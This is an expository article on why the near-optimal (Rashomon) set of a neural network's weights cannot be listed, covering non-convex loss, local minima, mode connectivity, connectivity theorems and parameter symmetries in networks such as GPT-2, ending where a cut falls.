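# Why the Near-Optimal Solutions of a Neural Network Cannot Be Enumerated

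## What listing every near-optimal network would mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Given an input x (the pixels of a photograph, say) and a setting θ of all the weights, the network computes an output f_θ(x). Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Engineers collect n examples, each an input x_i with a desired output y_i, and pick a loss function ℓ that assigns a penalty to each wrong output. Then they run a procedure that looks for weights with a small average penalty. That average is the training loss:

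L̂(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

The usual training procedure is stochastic gradient descent, which starts from random weights. For each small batch of examples, it computes which direction to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch, then moves all the weights a short step that way. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so two runs on the same data end at different weights.

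The people who use the network care about a different quantity, the true loss (or population loss) L(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], which is the average penalty over the whole distribution the examples came from. Nobody knows that distribution, so the training loss is used as a substitute and checked against examples held out of training. Both losses are averages, so they only loosely constrain what the network does on any particular input.

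Very different weights can reach nearly the same loss. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, recount an early demonstration by the statistician Leo Breiman, who retrained a small network 100 times from different random starts. He found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same thing in production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Varying choices as arbitrary as the random seed left held-out performance about the same but changed performance on stress tests (inputs built to probe one specific behaviour).

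A trained network's surprising behavior may come from the data and the training objective, or it may be an accident of that training run. A complete list of the networks that fit equally well would show which.

### The near-optimal set

Let L̂* be the lowest training loss that any setting of the weights can reach or approach. For a tolerance ε ≥ 0, the near-optimal set is

R(ε) = {θ : L̂(θ) ≤ L̂* + ε}

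Much of the literature calls this the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give four accounts of the same crime. Definitions vary a little. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure the tolerance from a reference model fixed in advance, while Hsu and Calmon set an absolute limit on the loss. An absolute limit has a practical advantage for neural networks because it doesn't require L̂*, which is usually unknown unless some network has already reached a loss close to zero.

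One can also define the set using the true loss instead of the training loss. This is the set one would ideally want, but Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) point out in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that nobody can ever explore it, because membership depends on the unknown data distribution.

R(ε) is a set of weight settings, a region of parameter space. The corresponding set in function space, {f_θ : θ in R(ε)}, contains the input-output functions that these settings produce. Several settings, often infinitely many, can produce the same function (a later section covers these symmetries), so the set of functions can be far smaller than the set of settings.

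*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) uses a still coarser version, which records only the pattern of predictions on the n training inputs. Yes/no classifiers can produce at most 2^n such patterns, so this set is always finite. But it is nearly useless for the present question, because all classifiers that get every training example right share one pattern, even though they may disagree on all other inputs.

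### Forced and optional behaviour

A behaviour is forced at tolerance ε if every member of R(ε) shows it, and optional if some member lacks it. If no member shows it, its absence is forced. Raising ε lets more networks in, so it can make a forced behaviour optional but never the reverse.

An unavoidable defect needs a different remedy from an optional one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks recorded a doctor's judgement that the rest of the image may not have contained, so an optimal predictor on those data would have to use them. Retraining with a new seed cannot fix such a defect, so the data or the objective has to change. If a defect is optional, some network without it has the same loss, and the task is to find that network.

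A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every near-optimal network. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five networks on an artificial problem in which two inputs, x₁ and x₂, matter equally, then asked which input counted for more in one particular prediction. Four networks ranked x₂ above x₁, and one ranked x₁ above x₂. That one had the second-lowest test error of the five, so there was no reason to dismiss it, yet averaging over the five hid its disagreement. Laberge and colleagues accept only statements on which all the good models agree.

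Confirming that a behaviour is forced means showing that every network in R(ε) has it, which checking five networks, or even five thousand, cannot do. It does not strictly require a list of the networks, however. Let φ(θ) be any number computed from a network, such as its output at some new input. If the smallest and largest values of φ over R(ε) are equal, that value is forced, and if they differ, the gap shows how much freedom the training objective leaves.

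Fisher and colleagues prove that such a range, computed from the training data alone, also covers the networks with near-optimal true loss. The price is a slightly larger tolerance. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to raise ε by

2B·√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where B limits how far any network's loss on one example can differ from the reference model's. For B = 1, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the increase is about 0.012.

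The smallest and largest values are hard to establish because a search can widen the known range but can't show that no near-optimal network lies outside it. A search can show that a behaviour is optional by finding a near-optimal network without it, but failing to find one doesn't show that the behaviour is necessary. Fisher and colleagues compute the extremes for linear models and some related models, where minimising the loss is a well-behaved problem, and call the computation for neural networks an open problem.

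Hsu and Calmon prove that a classifier with c classes needs at most c near-optimal networks to capture the whole spread of outputs at a given input, so ten are enough for ten classes. This holds for their measure of spread, even if the set of near-optimal networks is uncountable. But finding the right ones still requires searching the whole set.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with one unit and two weights, f(x) = a·max(0, wx), and a single training example with input x = 1 and target output 1. The loss is the squared error, (f(1) − 1)².

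If w is zero or negative, then f(1) = 0 and the loss is 1. A perfect fit therefore needs w > 0, which makes f(1) = aw, so aw must equal 1. The solutions form one branch of a hyperbola in the (a, w) plane, which includes a = 1 with w = 1, a = 2 with w = ½, and infinitely many other pairs. They all compute the same function, because a·max(0, wx) equals max(0, x) whenever w > 0 and aw = 1. So every solution gives f(−1) = 0, even though the data don't include x = −1.

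The conclusion still holds for any ε below 1. Membership still requires w > 0 and |aw − 1| ≤ √ε, so f(−1) is still exactly 0. At ε = 1, the set also includes networks with negative w, and f(−1) can take any value.

Now add a second unit:

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁x) + a₂·max(0, w₂x)

If a₁ = w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and a₂ = t, then f(1) = 1 for every t, and f(−1) = t. The network still fits the same example perfectly, but its output at −1 can now be any number. Earlier, f(−1) had to be 0 because the one-unit architecture was so limited, and the example contributed only the sign of w. "Forced by the training objective" is always shorthand for forced by the objective, the data and the architecture together.

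The larger network has infinitely many solutions even in function space, one function for each t. But doubling the input doubles each unit's output, so f(2) = 2·f(1) = 2 for every solution. Having infinitely many solutions, whether counted as weights or as functions, therefore does not by itself rule out properties that all of them share.

The two-unit network also shows how the training loss and the true loss can differ. Suppose that half of the true distribution is at x = 1 with output 1 and the other half is at x = −1 with output 0. The training loss on the single example is zero for every t, while the true loss is t²/2, which is zero only at t = 0 and grows with |t|.

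### Five tasks under one word

Papers on near-optimal sets tend to dismiss enumeration in a sentence. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) calls exact computation of the set generally intractable for neural networks. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes enumeration as infeasible for multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of network, and *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) uses a finite subset of m models in place of the full set. But "enumerate" can mean at least five things, and they would not all lead to the same conclusion.

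Listing every near-optimal network means writing them down one by one. With a finite list, one could test each network and settle whether near-optimality forces any given checkable behaviour. Real-valued weights rule out a finite list, even for the one-unit network. Computers store weights with finite precision, which makes the set finite, but even a very small network with 100 weights of 32 bits each has 2^3200 possible settings, a number with 964 digits. A huge number of candidates does not prove that listing the near-optimal ones is impossible, however. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) counts more than 9.338 × 10²⁰ decision trees of depth four on ten yes/no inputs, and also cites a practical method that finds the whole near-optimal set for sparse trees.

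A finite description is a formula that picks out all the members of a set at once. "aw = 1 with w > 0" is one, and it answers the question about f(−1) in one line. D'Amour and colleagues draw a comparison with a system of linear equations that has more unknowns than independent equations. The system has infinitely many solutions, but a single solution plus a few directions of free movement describes them completely. The definition of R(ε) is already a finite description of R(ε) for a network of any size, but nobody can read the answers off it. A useful description has to make questions about behaviour easy to answer, and finding one for a large network is most of the difficulty.

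Instead of listing every network in R(ε), one could list a cover, which is a finite collection of networks such that every member of R(ε) lies within some distance r of one of them. If φ changes by at most K per unit of distance, evaluating it on the collection gives its range over R(ε) to within Kr. That would be enough to show that a behaviour is forced, up to a small error. This approach can fail in two ways.

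- The distance has to respect the behaviour in question. Measured by loss on the training example, the two-unit networks with t = 0 and t = 1000 are at distance zero.
- Covers grow exponentially with dimension. A grid with ten values per weight has 10^N points for N weights.

Measuring the size of the set is a more modest aim than listing its members. Semenova and colleagues count the members when the models are discrete, and otherwise take a volume, which they may weight by a prior (a probability distribution fixed before seeing the data). They divide by the volume of the whole model class to get the fraction of models that are good. A prior or boundary is needed because the volume can otherwise be infinite, as is the area of the strip |aw − 1| ≤ √ε with w > 0 in the one-unit network.

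The size of the near-optimal set also depends on whether one measures its volume in parameter space or counts its distinct predictions on the data. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give an example of a class of one-threshold classifiers in which the good ones make up 0.4 of the class by volume and 3/11 by distinct predictions. They add that volume in parameter space can change even when the functions stay the same.

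Size would show how common a behaviour is, but not whether it is forced. For example, suppose the two-unit network's four weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and only the draws that fit the example almost exactly are kept. In these draws, either both w₁ and w₂ are positive and f(−1) = 0, or exactly one is positive and f(−1) is almost never 0. The two cases have prior probabilities of ¼ and ½, and the density of f(1) at the value 1 is about 0.184 in the first and 0.134 in the second. Multiplying each probability by its density and normalising shows that about 41% of the fitting volume has f(−1) = 0. If the prior's standard deviation is 2 instead, the share drops to about 28% for the same network and example.

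A behaviour can have a share of 100% without being forced. For example, "f(−1) is not 5" holds for the entire volume except a set of volume zero, but that set includes the network with t = 5, which is also a good solution.

A smaller set of near-optimal networks can contain more disagreement than a larger one. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks and counted how many came within a tolerance of the best. Pools whose networks differed only in starting weights often had fewer networks within the tolerance than pools whose networks differed only in data order, and often more disagreement over individual predictions.

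The remaining task is to draw fair samples, which are members of R(ε) chosen at random in proportion to their prior volume. Samples are good at showing that a behaviour is optional, provided the networks that lack it are not too rare. If all n fair draws show a behaviour, then with 95% confidence the exceptions fill at most about 3/n of the set. For a thousand draws that bound is 0.3%, and no finite number of draws reduces it to zero.

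All of this depends on the draws being fair, which repeated training does not guarantee. Apicella and colleagues call their pools empirical sets, which contain only networks that the particular training procedure can reach. Laberge and colleagues warn that such ensembles may understate the real variety of near-optimal networks.

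## Non-convex loss and the number of separate minima

The number of minima in a neural network's training loss is a poor guide to the size or shape of its near-optimal set. Non-convexity is a real obstacle to listing the near-optimal weights, but people often explain why nobody can list them by also citing the loss's exponentially many minima.

### What convexity provides

A loss is convex if, along the straight line between any two weight settings, it never rises above the straight-line interpolation of its values at the two ends:

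L̂(λθ + (1−λ)θ′) ≤ λL̂(θ) + (1−λ)L̂(θ′) for every λ between 0 and 1

Linear regression with squared error has a convex loss. A local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves. When the loss is convex, every local minimum is also a global one, because if some distant θ′ had a lower loss, a small step towards it would already reduce the loss. The near-optimal set R(ε) is convex too, since it contains every setting on the line segment between any two of its members. It is therefore a single connected region.

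Convexity also turns a local measurement into a fact about the whole space. Let g be the gradient at θ, which is the list of the loss's slopes in each weight. Then every other setting θ′ satisfies

L̂(θ′) ≥ L̂(θ) + g·(θ′ − θ)

The loss (w − 1)², with a single weight w, is convex. At w = 3 the loss and the slope are both 4, so every w above 3 has a loss above 4 and doesn't need to be checked. Where the slope of a convex loss is zero, no other setting has a lower loss.

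A local search can also find the range of a behaviour φ over R(ε) if φ is linear in the weights, as a linear model's output at a new input is. Once no small step within R(ε) raises φ, the search has found the largest value of φ over the entire set. This is a large part of why the near-optimal sets of some simple models have exact descriptions, which a later section covers.

Even the one-unit network f(x) = a·max(0, wx), with the single requirement f(1) = 1, lacks this property. The settings (a, w) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss. At their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), f(1) = 1.5625 and the loss is about 0.32, but a convex loss would be 0 there. At any setting with negative w, the loss is 1 and the gradient is zero, so a zero gradient no longer proves that a setting is optimal. The zero-loss settings still form one unbroken curve, though. Non-convexity alone doesn't split the near-optimal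 set into separate pieces, where a piece is a part whose settings can all be joined by unbroken paths inside the set.

In a second example, the near-optimal set does split. Suppose a two-unit network must output 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1. One unit must have a positive w and the other a negative w, but it doesn't matter which is which. Any path that swaps the signs passes through a setting where neither unit responds to one of the two inputs. The output for that input is 0 instead of 1, so the average loss is at least ½. The near-optimal set therefore has exactly two pieces for every ε below ½, but every zero-loss setting in both pieces computes the same function, |x|.

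### Ten billion minima from one neuron

The claim about exponentially many minima goes back to a theorem in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, a mid-1990s paper by Auer, Herbster and Warmuth. Their neuron has d inputs and outputs σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. They show how to choose n examples so that the squared error has at least ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

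The construction starts with one example, with input x and target 0.75. As w increases from zero, the example's loss dips where σ(wx) = 0.75, at about w = 1.1/x, and is nearly flat far from the dip. A larger x moves the dip closer to zero and makes it narrower. If n examples have the same target and inputs of very different sizes, each example's dip falls where the other losses are nearly flat, so the sum of the losses still has all n dips.

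For d inputs, the n examples can be divided into d equal groups, with the examples in group i nonzero only on input i. The total error is then a sum of d separate functions, one for each weight, each with n/d dips. Any choice of one dip per weight gives a local minimum. With 100 examples and ten inputs, each weight has ten dips, so there are 10^10 local minima. If the neuron also has a bias (an adjustable constant added to w·x), the guaranteed number is ⌊n/2d⌋^d, or about 9.8 million in the same case.

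The neuron can have separate minima only if the examples conflict, meaning that no weight vector fits them all exactly. Auer and colleagues prove that if some weight vector does fit them all, the error never decreases along a straight line away from it. Every minimum then has zero error, and a straight line of zero error joins it to that vector. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as examples, the neuron can fit any targets strictly between 0 and 1. Adding weights can therefore eliminate the separate minima.

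The number of separate minima also depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the error of a single logistic neuron is convex on any data. Auer and colleagues leave open whether natural data ever produce exponentially many minima.

### From the number of minima to the size of the set

Hsu and Calmon cite this theorem in a footnote to support the claim that a neural network's number of local minima grows exponentially with its number of parameters and determines the size of its near-optimal set. This inference fails even for the single neuron.

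If the same 100 examples instead have a target of 0.6 and inputs that differ enormously in size, every weight at a local minimum fits one of the ten examples in its group. Of the other nine, those with larger inputs push the neuron's output close to 1 and have a loss of about 0.16 each, while those with smaller inputs leave it close to ½ and have a loss of about 0.01 each. The best minimum fits the largest input in each group and has an average loss of about 0.009. The worst has an average loss of about 0.144. Only 8,008 of the ten billion minima have an average loss within 0.01 of the best.

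With the original target of 0.75, both losses equal 0.0625, so all ten billion minima are about equally good. But they are not separate at ε = 0.01. Every setting with non-negative weights has an average loss of at most 0.0625, which is within 0.01 of the best loss of about 0.056. The near-optimal set therefore contains all these settings, and all ten billion minima lie in one connected piece.

A large set doesn't need many minima either, as the one-unit network's single strip of infinite area shows.

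A single neuron has no bad minima when a perfect fit exists, but Safran and Shamir (2017) show in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that larger networks can. Their networks add up the outputs of k units of the form max(0, w·x), known as ReLU units. Another network of the same kind, whose k weight vectors are perpendicular and of length one, generates the targets, so a perfect fit always exists. They draw the inputs from a normal distribution and study the true loss over that distribution, so a small sample can't be the cause of the bad minima.

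They prove that for every k from 6 to 20 this loss has spurious local minima, which have a higher loss than the global minimum. They ran gradient descent until it stalled, then used exact arithmetic to check that the slope was almost zero and that the loss curved upwards in every direction. Together with a bound on how fast the curvature can change, these checks guarantee that a true local minimum lies within two millionths of the stopping point in every case.

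Training also often ends at one of these minima, especially in larger networks. Out of 1,000 runs at each size, 0.3% did so for k = 6, 34.6% for k = 10 and 94% for k = 20. Adding one spare unit reduced the share at k = 10 to 0.1%, but at k = 19 almost half the runs still got stuck. With two or more spare units, Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima in networks of up to 20 units.

Whether these minima belong to the near-optimal set depends on ε. Their average loss was mostly between 0.02 and 0.03, and no run stalled at a loss between 0.001 and 0.01. At ε = 0.01 they are outside the set, and training can stall at them before reaching it. At ε = 0.05 most of them would belong to the set. That tolerance is not especially loose here, because a network with all its weights at zero has a loss of about 3.9 for k = 6 and 35 for k = 20.

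Counting minima in parameter space also overstates how much they differ. The three runs that got stuck at k = 6 reached the same point, apart from the order of the units and input coordinates. Reordering six different units gives 720 separate points that compute the same function.

### Paths between trained networks

Experiments suggest that the solutions found by training large networks are much less isolated than claims of exponentially many minima imply. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights and looked for a path of low loss between them. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks trained to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes, test error reached 90%, which is no better than guessing.

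They then let the path bend. They fixed its two ends at the trained networks and added one adjustable weight setting θ to control the bend. At each step they picked a random point on the path, computed the loss there, and moved θ to lower it. The resulting curve for VGG-16 had a training loss of at most 0.04, the same as at its ends, and a test error of at most 7.01%, again no worse than the ends. On the straight line the training loss had reached 2.57. (Their training loss includes a penalty on large weights.)

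The networks along such a path differ in function as well as in weights. On CIFAR-100, Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of 50 networks from one path and got a test error of 21.0%, compared with 22.0% when they averaged only the two end networks. Relabelled copies of the end networks could not have produced that improvement.

Test error can also change along a path where training loss stays nearly flat. On one path, which joined two Wide ResNet networks through a single sharp bend, training loss never exceeded 0.037, close to the 0.035 at the ends, but test error rose from about 4.5% to 10.4% at the worst point. Test error stayed below 5% along a smooth curve between the same two networks.

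Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found similar paths using a method from molecular chemistry. They placed a chain of weight settings between two trained networks, moved each link downhill at right angles to the chain, and added links wherever the loss rose between existing ones. The barrier between two networks is the lowest peak loss that any path between them can have, so the highest loss on the final chain is an upper limit on it. If one path joins A to B and another joins B to C, the barrier between A and C is at most the higher of the two peaks. Nine paths that connect ten networks are therefore enough to bound the barriers between all 45 pairs.

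They did this for ten networks of each architecture and conjectured that the settings below a certain low loss form a single connected piece. How well the numbers support this depends on how strict the tolerance is:

| Network and dataset | Average training loss at the trained networks | Average peak loss on the paths | Rise in test error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 2.2 |
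| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.0022 | 0.0141 | 0.5 |
| DenseNet-40-12, CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 0.3 |
| DenseNet-40-12, CIFAR-100 | 0.0101 | 0.0808 | 1.4 |

These peaks are tiny compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. But the peak for DenseNet-40-12 is about six times higher than the trained networks' loss on CIFAR-10 and eight times higher on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, a typical path stays inside the near-optimal set at ε = 0.005 and leaves it at ε = 0.001. These results don't show whether a lower path exists, because the method only gives upper limits on the peaks.

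Later work supports this. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) connects independently trained networks through low-loss regions of several dimensions, whereas earlier work had found only curves. *Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape* (2023) estimates barriers from how long pairs of random processes on the loss surface take to meet, and reports generally lower barriers for large networks than for small ones.

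Every path in these experiments connects two networks produced by ordinary training. Experiments of this kind would therefore miss any separate piece of the near-optimal set that training never reaches.

### Proofs that the set is connected

A theorem can cover the solutions that training never reaches. Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, studies sublevel sets, which contain all the weight settings with a loss at or below some level α. R(ε) is the sublevel set at α = L̂* + ε. For fully connected networks with N training examples, he proves two results:

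- If one hidden layer has more than N units, then from any starting point some path leads as close as one likes to the lowest possible loss without ever going uphill.
- If the first hidden layer has 2N units, every sublevel set is connected, so R(ε) is a single piece for every ε.

Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, improved the second condition from 2N units to N + 1.

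The network that must output 1 at x = 1 and x = −1 illustrates the idea behind the improved proof. Suppose it also has a third unit whose output weight is zero, so the unit doesn't affect the output. The third unit can gradually take over the second unit's role. The second can then take over the first's role, and the first can take over the role the second had at the start. The two original units have then swapped roles, and the loss has stayed at zero throughout. Draxler and colleagues describe the same procedure for a small network that computes XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true).

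N + 1 units produce N + 1 lists of outputs on the N examples, and at least one of these lists must be a linear combination of the others. The other units can therefore take over the contribution of the unit that produced it, without changing the network's output on any example. That unit then no longer affects the output, so its incoming weights can take any value. Repeating this turns the first layer of one network into the first layer of another at constant loss, and the 2019 theorem covers the remaining layers.

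With only N units the argument can fail. Nguyen gives a two-layer case, with at least as many outputs as hidden units, in which the perfect solutions form a disconnected set. Each solution has a certain determinant that is never zero, and exchanging two hidden units flips its sign, so no continuous path of perfect solutions connects the two arrangements. Exchanging units does not change the function the network computes, so the solutions with a positive determinant compute the same set of functions as those with a negative one.

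These theorems assume conditions that are far from ordinary practice. The loss must be convex in the network's outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. The activation function must be strictly increasing or decreasing and take every real value. Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero, satisfies this, but plain ReLU does not. The later layers must also get narrower towards the output.

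The width condition is the hardest to meet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so a first layer of 50,001 units would need about 154 million weights, while the DenseNet-40-12 in the table has about a million in total. The theorems therefore don't explain the experiments. Nguyen also mentions a different approach from 2019, in which Kuditipudi and colleagues studied the connectivity of dropout-stable solutions, meaning networks that still do well after some of their units are removed.

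### A connected set without a certificate

Even a proof that R(ε) is connected would not restore the guarantees that convexity provides. Nguyen points out that connected sublevel sets don't guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum. They also don't guarantee that a search has covered the whole set.

The two-unit network with the single requirement f(1) = 1 shows why. Its zero-loss settings form one connected piece. If a search starts at a solution where w₁ and w₂ are both positive, any sufficiently small change keeps them positive, so f(−1) stays at exactly 0. For a linear model, this would prove that f(−1) = 0 at every solution, but in this network a longer path through the solutions leads to different behaviour. Along that path, the first unit comes to produce all of f(1), and w₂ passes through zero to a negative value. From there, f(−1) can take any value.

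Non-convexity therefore rules out a local certificate. The loss and its slopes around the networks found so far don't limit what other near-optimal networks do, and a search that has stopped finding new ones may have stopped too early. A method that analyzes the whole weight space could still provide a certificate, but the obstacle would then be the computation required.

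## Continuous families of equivalent solutions

The one-unit network had infinitely many solutions, all of which computed the same function. Networks of practical size have much larger families of equivalent solutions, which come from parameter symmetries. These are changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same on every input. A discrete symmetry produces separate copies of a solution, while a continuous one produces a curve or higher-dimensional surface of solutions. Listing functions instead of weight settings would remove these duplicates, but infinitely many different functions usually remain when a network has more weights than the training data can determine.

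### Reordering, rescaling and matrix changes

Take a network with one layer of h hidden units:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_hσ(w_h·x + b_h)

Unit i has incoming weights w_i, a bias b_i and an outgoing weight a_i, and σ is the activation function. The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so two units can exchange their weights and biases without changing f. The h units can therefore be ordered in h! ways, all of which give the same f.

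Other symmetries depend on σ. For ReLU, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) whenever c is positive, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c leaves f unchanged. Each unit has its own c, so h units give an h-dimensional family. The hyperbola aw = 1 is the case h = 1. Rescaling also changes how flat the loss looks around a solution, which matters for measuring volume. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, doesn't allow this rescaling. But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight leaves f unchanged.

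*Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) derives these symmetries from one condition. A linear change to the inputs of a layer's activation function gives a symmetry if it produces an invertible linear change in the function's outputs, because the next layer's weights can then undo it. With no activation function between two layers, every invertible matrix M meets the condition, since W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁). If the first layer has h outputs, M has h² free entries.

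Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain many such pairs of matrices. An attention head decides how much one position in a text should draw on another. It turns the vector x at the first position into a query xW_Q and the vector y at the second into a key yW_K, then takes their dot product as a score:

(xW_Q)(yW_K)ᵀ = x(W_QW_Kᵀ)yᵀ

The attention score depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product W_QW_Kᵀ, so replacing W_Q with W_QM and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the score unchanged for every invertible M. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) describe a second symmetry of the same form in each head, between the value matrix, which extracts the information to pass on, and the output matrix, which writes it back. They also note that the heads within a layer can be swapped without changing the layer's output.

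GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million weights in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads with 64-dimensional queries, keys and values. It also has a feed-forward part with 3,072 hidden units. The counts below are calculated from these sizes.

| Symmetry | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orderings of one layer's hidden units | 3,072! | a number with 9,382 digits |
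| Orderings of one layer's heads | 12! | 479,001,600 |
| Dimensions from query–key matrices | 144 heads × 64 × 64 | 589,824 |
| Dimensions from value–output matrices | 144 heads × 64 × 64 | 589,824 |

The continuous dimensions add up to 1,179,648, or just under 1% of the number of weights. The feed-forward units add no rescalings, because GPT-2 uses a smooth relative of ReLU that lacks the scaling property. The total leaves out some dimensions, such as those from the key biases. Each head adds a bias to its keys, which shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount. The attention weights computed from those scores stay the same, so the 9,216 key biases can take any value without affecting the model's output.

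### One representative per function

We could keep only one network from each family of equivalents. Mathematicians know these families exactly for some architectures. Sussmann proved in 1992 that, for almost all weight settings, two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function only if exchanging units and flipping signs turns one into the other (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023, *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*). A network with ten hidden units then has 2¹⁰ × 10! = 3,715,891,200 equivalent settings, all isolated points. We can select one by making every unit's incoming weight positive and sorting the units. Fefferman extended the theory to deeper tanh networks in 1994. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) reports that he gave conditions under which the function determines both the architecture and the weights, up to the standard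 symmetries.

"Almost all" excludes reducible networks, which could compute the same function with fewer units. A tanh network with one hidden layer is reducible if a unit's incoming weights or outgoing weights are all zero, or if two units have incoming weights and biases that are identical or opposite. Each of these conditions creates a continuous family of equivalent solutions. For instance, if two units have identical incoming weights and biases, their outgoing weights can vary without changing the function as long as their sum stays the same.

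Each of these families can still be reduced to a single representative. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives an algorithm that removes or merges redundant units, then fixes the signs of the remaining units and sorts them. Equivalent networks always produce the same result, so every function has exactly one representative. Farrugia-Roberts also shows that the networks equivalent to a reducible network form a connected set. If half of the units are redundant, a path of at most seven straight segments joins any two networks in the set. Reducible networks have zero volume in parameter space, but he cautions that training does not choose weights at random and may favour simpler solutions.

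Deep ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries, meaning those that reordering and rescaling do not explain (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023, *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*). Suppose a unit in the second hidden layer computes max(0, −u − 1), where u is the output of a ReLU unit in the first. Since u is never negative, the second unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weight and bias therefore have no effect, and neither does any change to its outgoing weight. Similarly, if two units in neighbouring layers are never active on the same input, the weight between them can vary without affecting the function.

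Such settings are not rare exceptions. In any ReLU network with a hidden layer, the settings with hidden symmetries fill a positive volume. Grigsby and colleagues also prove that when no hidden layer is narrower than the input, the settings without them do too. To see which kind is more common, they estimated the functional dimension of randomly initialised networks, which is the number of independent ways that small weight changes can alter the function. Hidden symmetries are likely absent where it reaches its maximum. They drew 5,000 settings for each architecture, with hidden layers as wide as the input:

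| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% at the maximum | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Widening only the hidden layers, with the input kept at five dimensions, slightly lowered the share instead of raising it. All these networks were tiny and untrained, so the percentages may not hold for trained models.

Removing redundant units does not eliminate continuous families of equivalent solutions in ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar construct a region of positive volume in which no unit can be removed, yet every network has a continuous family of equivalents beyond those produced by rescaling. This cannot happen in tanh networks with one hidden layer. Grillo and Montúfar also prove that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, some region of the weights has only the standard symmetries. A rule that sorts and rescales the units would therefore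 give unique representatives in one part of parameter space but leave duplicates in another.

Nobody has a general rule to replace it. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) consider a deep ReLU network that learns to reproduce another network from unlimited data, so its optimal weights are those that make it compute the same function. They measure the size of this optimal set by how many dimensions a random flat slice of parameter space needs to be certain to intersect it. They prove an upper bound on that number. A lower bound would require an explicit description of the set, which they call an open problem.

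A practical list would also have to merge networks that are almost equivalent, which is hard even in the simple tanh case. Farrugia-Roberts proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given network can be reduced to at most m units after changing each weight by no more than r. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

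Farrugia-Roberts's proof represents each hidden unit as a point in the plane, with its incoming weight and bias as coordinates. Several units can merge if one square with sides of length 2r covers all their points. Finding the smallest equivalent network nearby therefore includes the problem of covering points with as few squares as possible, and a suitable arrangement of points can encode any logic puzzle. He cautions that the proof concerns the worst case and that the networks training produces may be easy cases. A simple greedy algorithm already gives a useful upper limit on the number of units needed. His test also misses some near-duplicates, because networks with very different weights can compute similar functions.

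### Aligning trained networks

Differences in the order of their units might explain why independently trained networks look unrelated in parameter space. The straight line between two such networks usually crosses a region of high loss, although a curved path of low loss often joins them. Zhao and colleagues (2022) mention a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that reordering the units can bring solutions found by stochastic gradient descent into the same connected region of minima.

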